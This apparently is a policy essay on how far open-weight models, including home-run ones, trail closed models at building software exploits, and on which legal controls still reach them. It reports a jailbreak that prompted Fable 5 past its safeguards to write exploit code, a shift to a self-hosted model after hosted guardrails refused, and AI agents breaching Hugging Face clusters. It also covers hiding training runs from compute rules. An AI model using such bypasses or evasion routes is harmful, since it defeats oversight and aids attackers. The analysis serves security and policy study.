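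The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 reached 32% of the milestones, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the last one, which the best closed models reached for about 20 of the 41 flaws. A partial exploit may be useless to an attacker, so Kimi K3 was further behind at this skill than its overall score suggests.

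In all these comparisons, the testers turned off the American models' separate safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The lags therefore show how far open-weight models trail what closed models are capable of. Members of the public usually can't turn the filters off, so an attacker whose requests a closed model refuses may find a weaker open-weight model more useful.

### What changed with GLM-5.3

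Three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which did much better on ExploitBench. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted in April. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

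The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so a gap of 1.5 points could easily be chance. They are not fully independent, because the 410 attempts consist of ten at each of 41 flaws and some flaws are harder than others, but there is no sign of a large difference. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Anthropic concludes that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, though four successes alone are weak evidence for that.

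CAISI's assessment that September sounds less alarming. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking so far, but about four months behind the best American models. In its tests, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, against 100% for the best American model, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, against 44.4%. eWeek reports that Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

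The same model has scored 12%, 54% and 61% on the same benchmark. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Anthropic counted only complete exploits in single attempts, while CAISI gave credit for partial progress and took the best of three attempts. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April, while CAISI compared it with the best available in September. Anthropic's result sounds closer to parity than CAISI's, but matching an April model in August means being four months behind the frontier, which is the lag the government found. The two agree on this despite any commercial interest Anthropic has in warning about open-weight models.

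Long attacks remained difficult. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for any openly available model.

eWeek reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training, mostly more reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 gained the ability to build complete exploits without needing more memory to run. Kimi K3, which has four times as many parameters, had built none. A gaming GPU limits the number of parameters a person can run, but it doesn't put a fixed limit on what a model that fits on it can learn to do.

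Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 itself is still a datacentre model. The closest thing to a test of a home model came when Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits, with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. Anthropic regards Mythos Preview as the first model that could build such exploits on its own. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so for this one skill, models that run on a high-memory desktop may already be less than five months behind the frontier.

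That conclusion needs some caution because it depends on one session led by skilled researchers, and a success rate would be more informative than a single success. The home version also has to be compressed, and the three-bit copy seems to choose a different token from the original fairly often. The different token is not necessarily worse, but an exploit has to be exactly right, and a model that makes more small mistakes will need more attempts.

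The following table shows which estimates apply to home machines. The second and last rows are calculations from the release dates and scores above.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General ability | 6 to 12 months | Gaming GPU |
| From Epoch AI's index, February 2026 | General ability, one model | 10 to 12 months | Gaming GPU, though tested as a hosted model |
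| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open-weight models | 4 months | Mostly servers |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | Servers |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | Servers |
| From Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | One exploit by GLM-5.3-Flash | Under 5 months | High-memory desktop, at lower precision |

None of the hacking tests used a model small enough to run on a gaming GPU, so the best estimate of the lag for home computers is the general one, close to a year. AISI's results are a reason to expect a longer lag for long attacks.

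### Speed, cost and privacy

To write each token, a computer has to read all the weights the model uses for that token. A conventional 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at four bits, so a graphics card that reads 720 GB a second can produce at most 45 tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts models suit home computers because they use only some of their parameters for each token. With one that uses 3 billion, the card reads about 1.5 GB per token and could in theory produce tokens ten times as fast.

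Forty-five tokens a second is faster than most people read, and it is plenty for a conversation. It is slow for an automated attack. One of AISI's runs on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens. If the model had to write all of them at that speed, the run would take

100,000,000 / 45 ≈ 2.2 million seconds

or about 26 days. An attempt at one of the short tasks, with its limit of 2.5 million tokens, would take about 15 hours.

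These are upper limits, because much of the text an AI agent processes is text it reads, such as program code and the output of its own commands. A computer can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. If the model writes only 5 million of the 100 million tokens and reads the rest at 1,000 a second, the run takes less than two and a half days. The true figure depends on the task and the machine, but a person at home should expect a run to take days when a datacentre would take hours. That may not matter to a patient attacker with one target, but it rules out attacking hundreds of companies at once from one PC.

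Renting a model from a hosting company is faster and usually cheaper than running it at home. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Anthropic's eight-hour session with GLM-5.3-Flash would have cost $20.40. Hosting companies can charge so little because each time their servers read the model's weights, they generate tokens for many customers, while a home computer usually reads them for one person.

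The electricity alone could cancel out any saving from running a model at home. A computer that draws 500 watts for 26 days uses about 310 kilowatt-hours, which cost $46 at 15 cents each, the same as AISI's estimate for renting. An RTX 5090 costs another $2,500, which would pay for 54 rented runs with GLM-5.2. At 26 days per run, the card would take almost four years to do that many. GLM-5.2 is also far larger than any model the card can hold. Few people would buy a gaming PC to save money on hacking, but the calculation looks better for someone who already owns one or whose task involves mostly reading.

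Running a model on a home computer keeps its use private from the companies that host models or rent out servers. Saxe expects private use to change how criminals work, with one person managing a team of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them semi-autonomously. Small home machines are poorly suited to running such a team, since each agent needs its own cache and all of them share the same processor. They suit an attacker who needs a few tasks done privately, such as turning a known flaw into an exploit, and who can wait for the result.

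The same is true of defenders. A hospital that can't send patient data to another company could run a model overnight on its own desktop to look for signs of a break-in, and the low speed would hardly matter. Someone responding to an attack in progress would be better off with a fast hosted model, as long as it didn't refuse to help.

### Forecasts

In June 2026 Z.ai's founder predicted that an open model could rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This came true on one test within two months, when GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known security flaws. Axios reports that Fable 5 scored lower. But Z.ai measured GLM-5.3's score itself, on a test close to what it had trained the model to do, and CAISI still found a four-month gap a few weeks later. The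 prediction was also about open models in general, not just those that run on home computers, and GLM-5.3 needs a server.

In Lawfare, Uren forecast a model like Mythos 5 on every desk but gave no date. The measured lags allow a rough guess at when a gaming PC could run a model with general ability similar to that of the earlier Mythos Preview. If gaming PCs stay 6 to 12 months behind, that should happen between October 2026 and April 2027. The more recent estimate of 10 to 12 months narrows the range to February to April 2027. Both ranges assume that an unusually large jump at the frontier takes no longer to copy than a small one. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its own results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. GLM-5.3 has since repeated at least part of it, but with about 20 times as many parameters as a gaming GPU can hold.

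Faster progress by home models on one measure over two years is not enough to show that they will catch up with frontier models. In Epoch's data from 2025, the LM Arena ratings of home models were rising by 125 points a year and those of frontier models by 80. The gap was 79 points that August. If both rates held, it would close in about 21 months, and from May 2027 the best model in the world would fit on a gaming GPU. The rates will almost certainly change before then, because the developers of larger models could use the same methods and would have more memory.

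Models on home computers could catch up in hacking before they catch up in general ability. Within two months, Z.ai used more practice to turn a model that could not build complete exploits into one that sometimes could. A developer could give the same practice to a model with 32 billion parameters, or train it on the successful attempts of Z.ai's larger model. The small model might learn much less from this, and it would probably still struggle with long attacks.

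## Which controls a model on a home computer escapes

Before anyone can run a model at home, somebody has to train it on a large cluster, or distil it from a model that somebody else trained on one, and then publish the weights. Local use therefore doesn't defeat controls on training and publication. Those controls can still fail, mainly when a developer hides its hardware or works in a country that doesn't apply them.

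| Control | What it acts on | Does running a model at home defeat it? | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers | Companies, before they train or release a model | Only for models already published | Block new models |
| Compute thresholds | Large training runs | No, but most home-sized models fall below them | Impose testing and reporting on the largest models |
| Registration of clusters | Groups of datacentre chips | No | Tell a government who could train a large model |
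| Chip export controls | Foreign sales of datacentre chips | No | Slow foreign developers |
| Identity checks for hosted models | Accounts with a provider | Yes | Hinder misuse and distillation of closed models |
| Identity checks for rented servers | Customers of cloud companies | Yes, if the model fits at home | Cover open-weight models that need a server |
| Limits on publishing or hosting weights | Developers, download sites, cloud companies | Only for copies people already have | Delay or prevent new releases |
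| Limits on gaming GPUs | The home machine itself | No, but older cards keep working | Reduce the size of model that fits |

### Licences for developers

If a government refuses to license a model, the weights stay private and nobody can run it at home. The refusal does not affect models people have already downloaded, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B.

In the United States, licensing is still a proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills pending in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes as far as full licensing, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. danielms points to a fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development.

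American law limits how a licensing system could work. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may cover a model's algorithms or outputs to some degree but doesn't rule out regulation. The licensing agency would also need legal authority, and the government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Whether weights are speech matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because publishing a file looks more like speech than selling access to a service does.

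### What compute thresholds catch

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes the rules based on training compute as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Above 10<sup>26</sup>, California's SB 53 requires developers to be open about their safety practices and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US federal reporting rule with the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025.

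New York has also passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. But the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would leave stronger state laws in place.

Few models that fit on a gaming GPU come near these thresholds. A standard estimate of the computation in a training run is

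C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Take a conventional model with 32 billion parameters, about as large as a gaming GPU can comfortably hold, and suppose its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3-Flash. That comes to 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a little over half the European threshold and about 6% of California's. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token would need only 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

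Much larger open-weight models may also fall below the legal thresholds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters for each token. By the same formula, such a model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold and more than 400 trillion to reach California's. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of compute, so these figures show only that the first stage of training need not trigger either law.

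GLM-5.3's hacking ability improved during further training, after its initial training. Z.ai wrote in the *GLM-5.3* model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as further training increased. A threshold that counts only initial training would have given no new warning. Scher and colleagues try to close this gap in a 2025 proposal for an international agreement, which Rahman examines. The proposal would ban further training above 10<sup>23</sup> operations and initial training above 10<sup>24</sup>.

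Thresholds work better for the large models from which developers distil small ones. The developer of a large model may have to test it for dangerous abilities and report on them, so a government can at least learn what is likely to appear in smaller models later. But these legal duties don't extend to the small models, so a developer could distil a dangerous ability into a model that runs on a home computer without having to test that model.

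### Chips, accounts and rented servers

Export controls on chips don't affect a gaming PC that someone already owns, but they do affect which models that person can download next year. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only when there is something physical to track, such as goods with serial numbers. That includes datacentre chips but not downloaded files.

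Export controls on chips seem to slow Chinese developers without stopping them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but notes that DeepSeek still released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) likewise concludes that they can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead. Chinese developers can also get round the controls. Truth on the Market reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot AI had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. According to AEI, an American think tank, a Chinese developer reportedly trained a strong new model in June on Chinese-made chips, which American export controls don't cover. Since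 most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, any remaining delay also delays home users in the United States.

Identity checks on hosted models can't stop a local user, who needs no account. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable models for hacking, but someone with a downloaded model can ignore this. The checks may still affect which models people can download, because developers can distil from closed models through ordinary accounts. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model through a platform designed to avoid detection. If that is right, better checks might have weakened or delayed Kimi K3. They couldn't prevent distillation altogether, because a developer can also distil from its own large model or someone else's published model.

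Checks on people who rent servers matter for models too large to run at home, such as Kimi K3. American export law has a gap here. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not in itself an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. That could close the route through Thailand, but it wouldn't affect someone running Qwen4-35B-A3B on a home computer.

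A government could instead restrict home computers, for example by capping the memory of new gaming cards. By Epoch AI's formula, a 16 GB card can hold only about 12 billion parameters at four bits each, compared with 40 billion on a 32 GB card. A 16 GB cap would rule out many of the models that people now run. But existing cards would stay in use, and people could put two new ones in the same PC. The cap would also penalise everyone who wants the memory for games or video, and it would become less effective as small models improved.

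### Training without a datacentre

Governments can control training only if they can find the clusters. A frontier datacentre uses too much power and covers too much ground to hide, but a developer might split the same work between many small sites. Kryś and colleagues (2025) listed the dangers of this, including the spread of dangerous abilities and models that are harder to shut down, but did not estimate whether it was feasible at the frontier. Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) found that a developer could link 23 large datacentres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable for a single training run. Their aim was to get round the limits of local power grids, and the 10-gigawatt network would be too large to hide.

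Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulates a version meant to stay hidden. Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 datacentre chips. Rahman calls this the most restrictive proposal of its kind. The simulated developer keeps every site below that limit and connects them over a 100-megabit internet line.

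The method is called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, the sites compress their changes and exchange them, and every copy then continues from the average. This requires far less communication than normal training, in which chips exchange data constantly. It also wastes computation, and Rahman measures the waste in two stages:

C<sub>local</sub> = C<sub>throughput</sub> × η

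C<sub>quality</sub> = C<sub>local</sub> × χ

C<sub>throughput</sub> is the total computation the chips perform. The factor η, between 0 and 1, accounts for the losses that occur because the copies drift apart between exchanges and compression makes the changes they share less precise. The factor χ accounts for the loss that occurs when a site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer trains a small one for longer than is efficient. C<sub>quality</sub> is the computation that an efficient run in a single datacentre would need to produce an equally good model.

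| Threshold passed (C<sub>local</sub>) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run (C<sub>quality</sub>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> (Scher and colleagues) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

A determined company could afford to pass the European threshold in secret, which costs about three times as much as doing it openly. A small company could afford the costs in the top row. Secrecy is much worse value at California's threshold, where the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model that an efficient datacentre could match with about a fifth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

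Rahman's largest figures are the least certain. The biggest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a twentieth of the European threshold. The efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model, and the simulation extrapolates to up to 250 times as many. It also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text. However, Covenant-72B compressed its data more effectively than Rahman had first assumed, and researchers are still improving the method.

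None of this lets people train a frontier model on gaming PCs. One site in the European example costs about $900,000 and trains a model of 160 billion parameters on 16 datacentre chips with 2,304 GB of memory in total. That is about 14 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with half a byte to run a model at four bits. At the same ratio, a 32 GB gaming card could train a model of only about 2 billion parameters. Volunteers would need around 70 cards to hold one copy of the 160-billion-parameter model for training, and the cards would have to exchange intermediate results over the internet at every step.

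Finding hidden sites would be difficult but not hopeless. Rahman thinks limiting internet speeds and monitoring traffic would probably fail, since the sites need less than 40 megabits a second and can encrypt and disguise what they send. A register of chips looks more promising, because splitting a training run across sites takes more chips than doing it in one datacentre. A smuggler might get the 544 chips needed for the European example, but the 75,000 or so needed for the Californian one would be very hard to buy unnoticed. Chips could also report their location, or stop working unless the authorities renewed a licence. Rahman also suggests limiting the memory of unregistered sites, rewarding whistleblowers and using ordinary intelligence work. A limit of 1,000 GB, for instance, would cover every site in the table but not a 128 GB home desktop.

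Publishing a model would also risk exposing a developer that trained it in secret. Anyone with the weights can count the model's parameters and use test results to roughly estimate how much training it took, so a regulator would have good reason to ask where the training happened. Secret training is therefore more useful to a developer that intends to keep the model private than to one that wants it on thousands of home computers. Open-weight developers can more easily train openly in a country that allows it.

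### Three weeks in June

In 2026 the United States briefly restricted two American models while a Chinese company released an open-weight one. On 2 June, an executive order set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that three agencies were to design a classified test of hacking ability and decide which results would make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access up to 30 days early. Such a test would detect a sudden gain from further training, which a compute threshold would miss.

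A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would have to disable both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. R Street Institute reports that both models were off worldwide by midnight.

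According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit.

On 13 June, Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to subscribers of its coding service, and on 16 June it published the weights (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai advertised the licence on its model card as having "no regional limits" (quoted by SemiAnalysis). For two weeks, anyone in the world could download GLM-5.2 while American companies couldn't get Fable 5.

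Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the White House asking it to lift the restrictions. According to IAPP, they argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. On 26 June a second government letter exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

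On 4 August, the White House showed companies the review framework that the June order had called for. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework applies only to closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the government still hadn't published the framework in September.

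Ten days after that meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and chose to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking, but no American rule required the delay. Closed American models with similar abilities could face a government review of up to 30 days.

### How much the June case proves

*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support this for the abilities in the Amazon report. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic wanted its product back, so it had an interest in that result, but other researchers can repeat a test that uses public models.

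GLM-5.2 is weaker evidence than its timing suggests. CAISI found that its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and its general abilities to those of GPT-5.2, from the previous December. It was no substitute for Mythos 5. Nothing on record shows that it forced the government to end the controls, which were lifted after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards. The full model also takes up 1.51 terabytes, too much for an ordinary home computer, so that June most home users could neither access Mythos 5 nor run the full GLM-5.2.

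Anthropic switched off a model for everyone within hours. If somebody had found a dangerous use for GLM-5.2 on 17 June, Z.ai could have closed accounts on its own service but not disabled the downloaded copies. Hosting therefore lets a government correct mistakes, even if it used that power clumsily here. The episode also shows that a provider that can't tell its users apart has to cut off defenders along with attackers.

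The legal basis was doubtful as well. The Commerce Department relied on its authority over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown says that treating access to a model as an export is novel, and that using those grounds against every foreigner, regardless of country, is unprecedented. An essay in the Harvard Law Review made a related objection, that although each answer a model gives might count as an export, the order covered the models themselves. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

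Export law also fits published weights poorly. Tech Policy Press points out that when people abroad use a hosted model, its weights stay in the United States and only access crosses the border. Publishing a model's weights sends the technology itself abroad, but the US government has so far not restricted this. In January 2025 it adopted a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the rule didn't cover published weights, and the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

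### What a ban on open weights could reach

Two analyses in Lawfare examine what the law could do about open-weight models. Khawam, who favours export controls at the right chokepoints, starts from the June order. Of the controls considered here, those on chips, rented servers and unpublished weights have such a chokepoint, but a file on a private disk does not. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could carry it out, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology.

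A ban could apply to the developer, to the companies that distribute or host the weights, or to the people who possess them. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for targeting the distributors and hosts. It says that anyone who wants a dangerous model has to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these. It adds that governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people will always break the law.

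A ban on hosting would make the most capable open-weight models much harder to use but have little effect on the ones people run at home. The claim that bans are pointless is therefore weaker for large models than for small ones. Kimi K3 would fit on a cheap external hard drive, but running it takes an expensive cluster. A compressed copy of Qwen4-35B-A3B fits on a memory stick, and its owner can run it without a cloud company. A ban would still put off casual users and companies that obey the law, many of them defenders, but it is unlikely to deter criminals who already break into networks.

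The industry opposed any such step in a July letter that asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". According to ComplexDiscovery, 25 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. The version published by Microsoft (2026) concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace. It still rejects prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The concession is more persuasive because it goes against the signatories' interest, as most of those named sell chips, software or services that benefit from open-weight models.

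A ban on publication would take effect early enough to matter for home computers, but only the developer's own government can easily enforce one. For most of the strongest open-weight models, that is the Chinese government. The United States has threatened sanctions and trade restrictions against Chinese companies that distil American models, which might make the next model harder to train but can't remove Kimi K3 from computers that already have it. China could do more, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that it was apparently considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models.

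Chinese companies have a commercial incentive to publish model weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that they give the weights away to sell the services around them and make customers dependent. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the official signals as leaving open whether the government will restrict publication. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable, and Chinese regulation gives development and security equal emphasis. If China did stop its companies from publishing weights, home users would keep the models they already had but lose their main source of better ones.

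## Attack and defence in software security with current models

In 2026, some defenders had a head start of about four and a half months. On 7 April, Anthropic gave around 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was almost as good at building exploits. To benefit from a head start like this, defenders have to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes on every affected machine. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but fixing them still depends on people, and installing the fixes can take months or years.

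### What early access found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the project's first weeks. Cloudflare, an internet company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The clearest figures are in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026. If January was like the months before it, Mozilla fixed roughly as many bugs in April as in the previous 14 months combined (360 to 500). Of the 423, Mythos Preview found 271 that were fixed in Firefox 150 and about 37 that were fixed in other releases. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found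 the rest with other AI models or older methods. A few of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, which means that ordinary browsing could trigger them. They are not necessarily working attacks, because Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to check, and one bug is rarely enough to get through Firefox's layers of defence. Mozilla's engineers saw in the logs that the model had tried many times to break out by a route they had closed with an earlier redesign.

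### A better model or a bigger budget

Mozilla was getting good results before it had Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Fourteen were of high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. It is therefore unclear how much of April's jump came from the new model and how much from the effort put into using it.

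Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks to measure exploitation and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 well-known organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

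The code library curl is a useful test because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Only one of Mythos Preview's five reports turned out to be a security flaw, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools had. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so this is only weak evidence of what a model on a gaming PC could do. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch is more cautious and thinks Mythos's main advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms, which saves people a lot of checking.

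If Epoch is right, restricting Mythos Preview probably held back attackers more than it held back the defenders without access. Public models could already find flaws well, which is mostly what those defenders needed, but none was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building the working exploits that attackers need.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Anthropic has also used its models to scan open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what happened to the results:

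| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

The maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them and under 2% of all possible flaws. Not all the reported flaws in the table had been confirmed first, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. Only the other 1,862 reports came from the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Some of the confirmed flaws that went unreported were duplicates or problems the maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

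Maintainers were short of time from the start. In May, serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixes. Over roughly the next two months, the models found about 11,800 more possible flaws and maintainers fixed about 210 more. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the reports they already have.

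Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, doubts several of Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic's summary gave 421 fixes, but its detailed list showed only 202. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. At least 18 flaws had already been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Schneier also complained that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing a flaw before users have the fix would help attackers. It also says it may be missing fixes that maintainers didn't announce. None of this changes the main result, since even by the most generous count, far more flaws were found than fixed.

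Companies fixing their own code have done much better than open-source projects. Customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Their own paid engineers knew the code and didn't need to persuade anyone else to accept a change. In open-source software, four and a half months of early access turned up many flaws but led to only a few hundred fixes. Money for maintainers would probably have helped more than a better model.

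### A breach investigated with an open-weight model

Defenders also have to notice intruders and work out what they did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the breach that the company investigated with GLM-5.2. In July, a system of AI agents spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI monitoring flagged the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had touched, staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant giving a model large amounts of real attack code.

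After the guardrails of hosted models blocked its requests, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. This also kept the attack data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

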